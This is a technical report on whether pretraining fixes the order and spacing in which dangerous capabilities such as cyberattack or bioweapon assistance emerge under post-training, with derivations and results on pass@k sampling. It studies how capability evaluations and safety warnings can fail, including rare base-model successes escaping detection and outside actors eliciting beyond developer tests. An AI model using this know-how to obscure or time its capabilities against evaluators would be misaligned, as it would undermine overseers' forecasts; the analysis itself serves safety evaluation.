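# Whether Pretraining Fixes the Order in Which Dangerous Capabilities Can Be Unlocked

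## The question and the two views

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into something people can use, relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in its own successful attempts at a task. Researchers disagree about how much post-training can change. Some hold that it only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, pretraining may also determine which dangerous capabilities a model shows first and how far the others lag behind. Others hold that enough reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked, in which case nobody can safely predict the order or the lag from the pretrained model.

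### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and it writes a whole answer by adding one token at a time (Lambert 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions fit the training text. The result, before any post-training, is called a base model. A base model continues documents, so when given a question it may produce an answer or more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text.

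Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, much as it predicted text in pretraining. The answers can come from people, a stronger model or a search program. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that the source of the answers, more than the method, determines what fine-tuning can teach.

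Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. In its older form for language models, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to score well with the second. For many reasoning tasks, a program can check the outcome instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this checkability as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. A developer picks problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the token sequences that earned a 1 more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with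 the updated model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts, for every training step.

The algorithm learns only from attempts the model makes. If all 16 rollouts on a problem fail, they all score 0, and the algorithm has no difference between them to learn from. Much of the disagreement stems from this limitation.

Developers now run several such stages in a row. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lists the stages for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), and then on general tasks.

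Researchers measure what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does, by sampling many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves in 1% of independent attempts contributes 0.01 on average to pass@1 and about 0.63 to pass@100. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a small mathematics model on 29 school-level problems, chosen because the base version's most likely answer was wrong and the trained version's was right. Over 64 samples per problem, the base version had a pass@1 of 0.235 and a pass@64 of 1.00, so it could already produce a correct answer to all 29. The set is small and the problems are easy, and the paper also reports that longer training brought some modest improvement in reasoning, which it does not attribute to better access to solutions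 the base version could already produce.

A solution is "within reach" if a model samples it often enough for someone to find it in a feasible number of attempts. These solutions make up the model's effective support. The definition needs a practical limit because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Li and Liu use the term accessible support for nearly the same thing as effective support, and they add that it depends on the budget, the sampling method and the test as well as on the model.

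### Elicitation and dangerous capabilities

Elicitation is any effort to bring out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Li and Liu use the word more narrowly, to mean making reachable behaviour more reliable. Safety researchers care about elicitation because a model's everyday performance can understate what a determined user could get from it.

The capabilities of most concern are help with making biological weapons, cyberattack, and autonomous action, meaning long stretches of consequential work without human direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind handles possible misuse. The company builds test tasks that stand in for a harmful capability and ties a score on them to a capability threshold, a level at which misuse could occur. The company can argue that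 a model below the threshold is unable to cause the harm, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards for a model above it.

### The reweighting view

On the reweighting view, post-training only changes the probabilities of behaviours that the base model already produces. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this view in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. In a comparison on 300 prompts, human raters judged its replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later tuning teaches them which format to use with users.

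The experiment supports less than the hypothesis claims. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the tests mostly measured chat, where changes of style can improve results a lot, and left open whether post-training improves skills such as mathematical reasoning. A model's pleasant answers about holiday plans are weak evidence of how well it would find software vulnerabilities.

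Nathan Lambert also thinks post-training draws on what pretraining put there, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in Interconnects, he compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then finds most of its speed in adjustments. His example is a small open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 through changes to post-training, with most of the pretraining untouched. He thinks such training can change more than format, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems produces long chains of reasoning and higher scores on a wide range of tests. But he takes these behaviours to have been latent after pretraining. As support, he notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems does more than millions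 of worked examples did, which is what one would expect if the training were drawing out something already there.

That is suggestive, though efficient training could have other causes. Lambert also concedes it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and recommends assuming that pretraining supplied it. That assumption can be sensible for building models and still be a poor basis for a safety forecast.

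Later work added evidence for this view. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions once both get enough attempts. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning changes the model's choice at a few uncertain points, where it promotes tokens the base model already ranked highly. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends the view to models that issue search queries, but its conclusion depends heavily on what counts as the same behaviour. Of the query sequences that the reinforcement-trained model produced, 83.9% appeared in none of the base model's attempts at the same problem. The researchers still class the change as reweighting, partly because supervised fine-tuning replaced even more of the sequences (97.7%) and partly because they judge that the underlying set of strategies hardly grew.

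### The expansion view

On the expansion view, extended reinforcement learning can produce strategies outside the base model's effective support. The view originated with game-playing programs. Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by imitating 100,000 strong amateur games and then by playing against themselves. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation. It started with only the rules, placed stones at random, and improved through self-play. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it developed unconventional strategies that went beyond the new moves of the earlier AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaZero, also played chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to Google DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero rediscovered familiar human ideas about chess openings and king safety, then added its own.

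David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, apply the lesson to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond human ability, and that the field lost something when it moved from self-taught programs to models trained on human text. They connect the two approaches with the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

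Go is an imperfect analogy for most of what language models do because every finished game has a winner, so even two players who place stones at random produce wins and losses for the algorithm to learn from. A hard mathematics problem can return nothing except failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the problems at the edge of a model's ability, where it most needs new methods, are the ones that supply no signal. Its remedy is a graded sequence of training problems. Sun and colleagues, who also hold the expansion view, first reward programs for each test they pass and later reward only complete success. To judge such claims fairly, the curriculum paper proposes giving the model the same large number of attempts before and after training, and counting expansion only if the trained model solves problems that it never solved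 before.

The two camps partly agree. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and they found that training on a stronger model's answers adds new reasoning patterns. Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training set-up is weaker. The remaining dispute is over how often the training developers actually do takes a model beyond its starting reach, and whether it does so for the capabilities that matter.

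### Order and size

People often confuse two claims about what pretraining fixes. The first is that it fixes the order in which elicitation unlocks capabilities, so if the base model is closer to being useful for cyberattack than for biological weapons, cyberattack will come first. The second is that it fixes the size of the gap between the two capabilities. The second claim implies the first, but the order can stay the same even if the gap shrinks to almost nothing.

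Neither claim follows from the reweighting view alone. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each behaviour by a factor that grows with its reward, so a developer who rewards success at hacking exercises and never trains on biology can widen, close or reverse gaps between capabilities without creating any new behaviour. The expansion view does not imply that the order must change either, since training could open up new strategies for both capabilities and leave the same one ahead. The claim that pretraining fixes the order therefore needs the condition "under comparable elicitation effort", and comparable effort is hard to define for tasks as different as hacking and biology.

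### Three scales for a gap

A capability gap is the difference, on a stated scale, between two capabilities of one model or between two models on one capability. A gap compresses when it shrinks under elicitation. The scale has to be stated because whether a gap compresses depends on it.

The simplest scale is points of accuracy, on which scores of 50% on one test and 10% on another are 40 points apart. On the log-odds scale, the gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two capabilities' odds of success, p/(1 − p). This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is hard to gain. The third scale is the resources required, which can mean the number of attempts needed for a success or the training compute needed to reach a threshold.

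Suppose a base model succeeds at task A in 10% of attempts and at task B in 1.2% (one in 82), and each round of elicitation multiplies the odds of success on both tasks by nine.

| Stage | Success on A | Success on B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Average attempts per success (A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1.2% | 8.8 | 2.2 | 10; 82 |
| After one round | 50% | 10% | 40 | 2.2 | 2; 10 |
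| After two rounds | 90% | 50% | 40 | 2.2 | 1.1; 2 |
| After three rounds | 98.8% | 90% | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.0; 1.1 |

The gap between A and B widens and then narrows in percentage points, stays constant in log-odds, and shrinks from the start in attempts. If the threshold for both tasks is 50%, A crosses it after one round and B after two, so the gap in training compute is exactly one round, however much compute a round uses. Somebody who compared only the last two rows could correctly report that elicitation had compressed the gap in points and in attempts, but would miss that B is still one round behind A.

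Each scale has its own defect. Points make any two capabilities near the ceiling look closer than they are. Log-odds break down when a model never succeeds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and no successes in 128 attempts only puts a rough upper limit on the true rate. Cost depends on what one counts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts information, measured as the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the paper estimates it from above. Base models could already reach strong scores on mathematics, translation and instruction-following, but the programs needed to get the most out of them typically ran to megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same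 scores. Post-training therefore added little to the best reachable score here but greatly reduced the program length needed to reach it, so supporters of either view could cite the result.

### What compression does to a warning

The cost scale matters most for safety, once we convert it into time. A developer who sees a model cross its first dangerous threshold learns that it may cross others, and can use the time before then to prepare. Shah and colleagues plan on this basis, with the developer forecasting when a model will reach a threshold and readying safeguards for that date. Preparing for one danger often does little to protect against another. For example, rapidly patching software flaws, one of the measures they list against cyberattack, does not protect against a pathogen.

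In the invented case, the warning lasts one round of elicitation. If rounds take six months and the developer tests after each, it has half a year to prepare for B. If the developer runs three rounds in one training campaign and tests only at the end, A and B cross together and there is no warning, even though the log-odds gap is the same. Shah and colleagues rely on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities do not jump when inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They say explicitly that this does not limit speed in calendar time, and it also does not ensure that two particular capabilities arrive at different times.

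The two views also have different implications for testing. If post-training only reweights, testers can sample a base model many thousands of times, look for rare successes at dangerous tasks, and get a rough list of what later training will make reliable. If it expands, repeated failures by the base model are much less reassuring. The developer's own elicitation doesn't settle what a model can be made to do either. Shah and colleagues caution that a bad actor may put in far more effort than the developer's testers did. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, others can carry out the remaining rounds where no developer is testing.

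## What theory says about order and gaps

In the simplest mathematical model of post-training, the developer rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for drifting away from the base model. For any given reward and penalty, one can work out exactly which trained model does best, and so what happens to each capability. This result is the purest form of the reweighting view. It supports the claim that pretraining fixes the order of capabilities only under strong conditions, and it does not support the claim that gaps in accuracy survive post-training.

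### The reweighting formula

Take a single prompt. Every complete answer has one probability under the base model and another after training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by base probability. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers the base model rarely gave. The developer maximises

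average reward − β × divergence,

where β is the price of drifting. A large β keeps the model close to its base version.

Suppose the developer moves a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The average reward changes in proportion to the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between the two log ratios. At the optimum no such move helps, so the quantity reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

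new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that the optimum is unique. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because giving it any probability at all would make the divergence infinite.

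Now take a right-or-wrong reward of 1 or 0, and let p be the base model's success rate, meaning the total probability of all its correct answers. After training, the success rate is

p × exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p × exp(1/β)).

The odds of success have grown by a factor of exp(1/β), so the log-odds have risen by exactly 1/β. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression, but its β is the inverse of the one used here. It also points out that the probabilities of all correct answers grow by a common factor. This ideal kind of training therefore makes success more common without changing the mix of successful methods. An unusual method that accounted for one in a thousand of the base model's successes still accounts for one in a thousand after training.

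### Equal pressure on two capabilities

The following result about capability gaps is this report's own derivation from the formula, not a published finding. The formula adds 1/β to the log-odds regardless of p. If two capabilities get the same reward and the same β, the log-odds of both rise by 1/β. The gap between their log-odds therefore stays the same as in the base model, and so does their order.

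Take an easier task that the base model solves once in 100 attempts and a harder task that it solves once in 1,000,000.

| Odds multiplied by | Added log-odds (1/β) | Easier task | Harder task | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 98.0 | 9.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 99.9999% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 9.2 |

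As in the earlier invented case, the accuracy gap widens and then closes, here through reweighting alone. A nearly closed accuracy gap is therefore no evidence against the reweighting view. That view predicts that the log-odds gap and the order persist under equal pressure, so a fair test has to measure those.

The probability of success on the harder task also rises abruptly. As β falls from 0.087 to 0.062, the multiplier on the task's odds grows from 100,000 to 10,000,000, and the probability rises from 9% to 91%. Li and Liu describe the general case, in which a rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds its disadvantage in log probability. A capability can therefore appear to jump even when a developer relaxes the penalty smoothly.

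If β falls to zero, the model gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model gave them. Every capability with a nonzero base rate then reaches 100%, so no gap remains on any scale of success. The tasks differ only in how far the model has moved from the base model. Wu and colleagues show that conditioning a model on success produces a divergence of −log p, where p is the base rate. This is 4.6 for the easier task and 13.8 for the harder one, which has a base rate of one in a million. By this measure, the harder task is only three times as far away.

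### What sampling adds

It looks close because the formula assumes that the training algorithm takes every possible answer into account. A real algorithm learns only from the answers the model samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a developer uses all 768 rollouts of a training step, the number Sun and colleagues used, on one of the two tasks. On the easier task, the step yields about eight successes on average and almost always at least one. On the harder task, the chance of any success in a step is 0.08%, so the first success takes about 1,300 steps on average.

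The same arithmetic limits testers who want to rank capabilities by base rate. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row establish, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A capability with a success rate of one in a million and another at one in a billion would both fail every time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million failed attempts. The base model may well have a definite order of capabilities below that level, but nobody can determine it by sampling.

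Shu and colleagues study training on a single stored set of attempts from the base model, weighted as the formula requires. Producing a target model that mostly gives rare correct answers takes on the order of 1/p attempts, and more passes over the stored data cannot make up for successes the base model never produced. They propose sampling again from the improved model, treating it as the new reference and reapplying the formula.

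Suppose each round multiplies the odds of success by ten, and the developer collects enough attempts in each round to expect one success. The harder task needs 1,000,000 attempts in the first round, 100,000 in the second, 10,000 in the third and so on, for about 1.1 million in total. The easier task needs about 111. Fresh sampling reduces the attempts needed in later rounds, but the base model's success rate still determines how many the first success takes, so the totals still differ by a factor of 10,000.

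### From base rates to an order of unlocking

A simple model of training gives the same dependence in time. This estimate was also derived for this report. In the model, a single number θ, the log-odds of success, determines the success rate p on one task. With an exact gradient, policy gradient changes θ in proportion to how fast p rises with θ, which is p(1 − p). Since each unit of θ in turn changes p by p(1 − p), p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)² when training time is measured in units that make the learning rate 1.

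When p is small, the rate is close to p². One factor of p is there because successes are rare, so there is little to learn from. The other is there because a given rise in log-odds adds very little to a success rate near zero. Solving the equation gives the time to reach 50% from a starting rate p:

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 × log((1 − p)/p).

The first term dominates for small p. The easier task reaches 50% after 108 units of time and the harder one after 1,000,027. Tasks with higher base rates are therefore unlocked earlier, with delays roughly proportional to 1/p.

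Halfway through the wait, the success rate on the harder task has only doubled, to two in a million. After 99% of the wait it is one in 10,000, and it rises to 50% in the remaining 1%. A developer who tests at regular intervals would probably record no successes in test after test, then find that the model has the capability.

In this model, the order holds but the log-odds gap changes, even though both tasks train for the same time. When the easier task reaches 50%, the harder one has barely moved, and the gap has widened from 9.2 to 13.8. Equal training time puts unequal pressure, as the formula defines it, on the two tasks because policy gradient pushes hardest on tasks that the model solves about half the time.

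This depends only partly on the algorithm. An algorithm that raised θ at a steady rate, however rare success was, would need time proportional to the log-odds distance, so the harder task would take only three times as long as the easier one. But a model that learns from its own scored attempts gets no information about which way to move until one succeeds, and that takes 1/p attempts on average with any algorithm.

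### Support and coverage

In the best-known formal result on the reweighting side, Wu and colleagues prove that training on a model's own attempts cannot discover a correct solution if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Real models never do, because softmax, the function that computes their token probabilities, always returns values above zero. Wu and colleagues therefore substitute a practical cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000, which is the same idea as the effective support.

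A weaker theorem covers solutions below the cutoff. It sets an upper limit on the probability that one more update can give such a solution. The limit rises with the size of the reward push, the share of deliberate exploration in the training, and the model's existing divergence from its base. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. Taking the easier task from 1% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 1.6. The theorem therefore restricts only training that has hardly changed the model, and it gives little support to strong claims about extended reinforcement learning.

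Trained models perform worse in tests than the reweighting formula predicts. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting can never lower pass@k, for any k. They then compared AceReason-Nemotron-1-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the model it started from, using 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question elsewhere. The trained model solved 28 questions that the starting model did not, and failed to solve 56 that the starting model did. Both solved 2,715. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be due to chance, because a question solved once in thousands of attempts can go unsolved in the next sample. Still, losses exceeded gains in every overall comparison between a trained model and its starting point. So real training does something besides reweighting, and in these tests the extra effect was mostly harmful.

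Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the fixed cutoff with a sampling budget. They analyse Best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and letting a checker pick the best. For a reference solver that does well on the task, the coverage profile at N is the share of the solver's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give. They prove that with a number of samples proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of the reference solver by an amount proportional to this share. If the reference solver always gives one standard answer, the easier task counts as covered at N = 10,000 because the model is only 100 times less likely to give that answer, while the harder task does not because the model is a million times less likely to.

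Coverage also explains why a developer can't infer the order from the pretraining loss. The loss is an average over all text, while coverage depends on the rare cases where the model gives a good answer far too little probability. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the average error fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the average error did. The order of rare capabilities could therefore differ between two base models with equal losses.

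This result has two limits. The proof is for Best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that the need for coverage is less well understood in reinforcement learning proper. They also assume that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task with some minimum probability, which is reasonable for ordinary mathematics, but whether it holds for a dangerous capability is often the question in dispute.

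### The barrier and ways past it

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) does treat reinforcement learning. In its model, each prompt has exactly one right answer, a sequence of N tokens with k options at each position. Training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, a version of policy gradient can reach an error of ε using a number of reward checks that grows as 1/α + 1/ε. This result is a proven counterpart to the 1/p estimate above, in a richer model where all prompts share the same trainable parameters.

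When the base model does no better than random guessing, α is about 1/k^N, which is one chance in 10^20 for 20 tokens with ten options each. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier and prove that, in the worst case, no post-training algorithm that uses only final outcomes can overcome it efficiently. Better pretraining algorithms do not help much unless there are enough worked examples to make the base model nearly perfect.

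The barrier depends on scoring only the finished answer. If the checker can confirm after each token whether the answer is right so far, the model can search one position at a time, at about ten tries per position, so a 20-token answer takes about 200 tries instead of 10^20. The paper proves that with such token-level rewards, the number of tries needed grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of exponentially. In its simulations, prompts that started with a success probability near zero stayed near zero under outcome rewards but improved under token-level rewards.

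The result is less practical than it sounds, because building a checker that can grade every token of a solution nearly requires having the solution. Developers can more plausibly give partial credit for a few intermediate stages, and even that can change the order in which capabilities unlock. For example, the harder task might have a success rate of one in a million because it takes three steps in a row, each with a 1% chance. With a reward for each step, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 300 in all. Another task might have the same success rate because it depends on a single improbable insight, in which case partial credit doesn't help. Under the 1/p rule, both tasks would unlock at the same time, but with intermediate checks the first takes thousands of times fewer attempts.

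Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and creation on cases like this. Their account is named after free energy, the quantity in physics that the reward-and-penalty objective resembles. In this account, elicitation extends to rare behaviour that appears only in a larger sample. Other behaviour lies behind a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate states that ordinary sampling cannot complete. Crossing it requires changing how the system generates attempts, for example through search, tools or rewards for single steps, which they count as creation. Behaviour outside the base model's support requires new information.

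The account helps identify what kind of evidence a claim needs. It is less useful for forecasting because it attributes any real expansion to whatever accompanied the reward. Developers can combine rewards with search and tools, and a safety team needs to know what the combination can do.

Help from outside the model lowers the barrier too. In *MInTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) let a second model interrupt the first model's attempt, replace a faulty step with a short correction and hand control back. They assume that the first model gives the right next token at least some minimum probability ν, and they prove that N perfect corrections can expose solutions up to (1/ν)^N times less likely than those it would normally find. If ν is 1%, two corrections give a factor of up to 10,000, which is just enough to raise the chance of solving the three-step task from one in a million to one in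 a hundred.

The helper need not be much stronger than the learner. In the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model corrected models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and the results beat the strongest competing method by up to 9.44 percentage points. Performance peaked at a moderate amount of intervention. A model can learn from some solutions that are too rare for it to sample, but it can't learn reliably from solutions too far from what it usually produces. With such a helper, which capability arrives first depends on what the helper knows as well as on the base model's rates.

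### When the base model learns the wrong lesson

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that a success can push the model in the wrong direction, which did not happen in the results discussed so far. They treat reasoning as a chain of choices among primitive skills the model already has, with a checker that grades only the final answer. Their task-advantage ratio for a choice is the probability of eventual success if the model makes that choice, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Training reinforces choices with a ratio above 1 and suppresses those with a ratio below 1.

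If the correct choices all carry a clear advantage, training finds the right chain in a number of steps that grows with the square of its length. That count somewhat understates the work, because failed samples don't count as training steps. In the model, the algorithm samples each prompt until it gets a success, which still takes about 1/p attempts.

Without an advantage for the correct choices, training can settle on a wrong chain. In an invented example, a weak base model answering a yes-or-no question tries a sound method half the time but succeeds in only 2% of those attempts. The rest of the time it guesses and is right half the time. The ratio of the sound method's success rate to that of guessing is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, so training pushes the model towards guessing. If the question instead asks for a number and guesses never work, every success comes from the sound method, and training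 reinforces it.

With the same training, the yes-or-no task can rise from 26% and stall near 50%, while the numerical task can start at 1% and overtake it. The base success rate is a poor guide to the final order here because it mixes competence with luck, and only competence can grow. A model that could already carry out the method correctly 80% of the time would have learned it on both tasks.

Barzilai and colleagues leave out the penalty for drifting from the base model, so the reweighting formula does not apply to their training. They still assume, in line with the reweighting view, that the primitive skills are fixed and that training only changes which of them the model selects at each step. Under this assumption, training can produce new chains of existing skills but no new primitive skills. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question.

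### Objections to the order

The support theorem's condition never holds in a real model, as Wu and colleagues concede, because softmax gives every output some probability. The remaining limit is the cost of sampling, which falls over time. A million attempts at a short programming problem may be affordable, but a million attempts at a task that takes a model hours of work with tools probably is not, at least for now. Dangerous capabilities often involve long tasks, so the limit may hold better for them than for school mathematics, but it depends on cost rather than on any permanent property of the base model.

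A more serious objection is that training on one task changes behaviour on others, because real networks use the same weights for everything. The reweighting formula treats every prompt separately, and Barzilai and colleagues even assume that choosing a skill at one step has no effect on choices at other steps.

Suppose training raises the easier task's log-odds by 9.2, and half of that gain carries over to the harder task. The harder task's success rate then goes from one in a million to one in 10,000, and by the 1/p rule the remaining wait shrinks by a factor of 100, with no rollouts on the harder task. Uneven transfer can also change the order. A capability that started at one in ten million and received 80% of the gain would rise to about 1 in 6,300, passing one that started at one in a million and received none. The 80% figure is invented, and there is no theoretical estimate of how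 much ordinary training on programming would help with cyberattack. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow prompts to share what is learned in training, and their barrier still holds, but it is a worst-case result, and real tasks may overlap far more than in the worst case.

The theory is more definite about how much unequal training it would take to reverse an order. Under the reweighting formula, the harder task's odds need an extra factor equal to the ratio of the two base odds, which is about 10,100 in the worked example. In the one-number model of training, the harder task needs roughly 9,000 times as much training as the easier one to reach 50% at the same time. Few developers would do that by accident. But if the base rates were 1% and 0.5%, about twice as much training would be enough, and developers often put twice as much effort into one skill as another because customers want it. Under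 outcome rewards, a thousandfold difference in base rates is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which capability comes first, but a twofold difference is almost no help in predicting the order.

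## What the base model already does when sampled many times

Training may unlock capabilities roughly in the order of the base model's success rates, which can be measured directly by giving the model the same problem hundreds of times and counting its correct answers. Yue and colleagues did this for several open models, before and after reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the base models usually solved more problems than the trained ones. This result supports the main claim of the reweighting view but conflicts with the simple formula behind it.

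### Pass@k before and after training

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 at 8 billion) with versions from SimpleRLZoo, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models and rewards only correct answers. The test questions ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Each model made 128 attempts at each question in most sets and 1,024 in the competition sets.

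The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME scores. These initially led by nearly 30%, but the base models still overtook them.

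They found the same pattern in programming and in geometry problems with pictures. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. In both areas, however, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning on a raw base model is unstable there. One had been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. These comparisons therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to earlier post-training, and only the mathematics results concern base models.

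Two pass@k curves can cross because pass@k is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises eight of them to 60% but lowers the other two to 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%. Pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 82%, because the model now usually fails to solve those two problems even in 128 attempts.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH500.

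| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The model's single-attempt score rose throughout training, while its score over 256 attempts mostly fell. The losses at k = 256 were much smaller than the gains at k = 1, and after 150 steps the trained model was a point ahead of the base model on MATH500. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms. One of them, Reinforce++, left the model about half a point ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems, which is nearly a tie. The base model usually led at large k in these training runs, but not always. Some of the narrowing may come from repetition, since 450 steps with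 128 prompts each take the model through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times.

### Lucky guesses

A correct answer after a thousand attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems, meaning those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they first discarded 12 questions that the 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally get right without writing out any reasoning. The curves for the other 18 questions looked much the same as before. The base model had solved seven hard questions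 among those 18. Leaving out one unclear case, it had a sound solution for five of the remaining six. The trained model had a sound solution for four out of six.

Guessing doesn't explain the crossing curves. The AIME check covers very few questions, but the programming results agree with it, and a program that passes every test is hardly ever a lucky guess. Guessing would ruin the same measurement on a multiple-choice test, where picking at random among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their picture problems for this reason, and anyone ranking hazardous knowledge by pass@k would have to do the same.

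### Whether the trained model's solutions were already there

The crossing curves show only that the base model solves more problems, so the trained model might still solve some that the base model does not. Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved. On AIME, the 7-billion base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of them among the 23. The exception, problem 430, could be a real gain or the result of chance in sampling, which may also explain some of the losses.

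Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low when the base model assigns a text high probability. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's own most typical answers. From this and the lists, they conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

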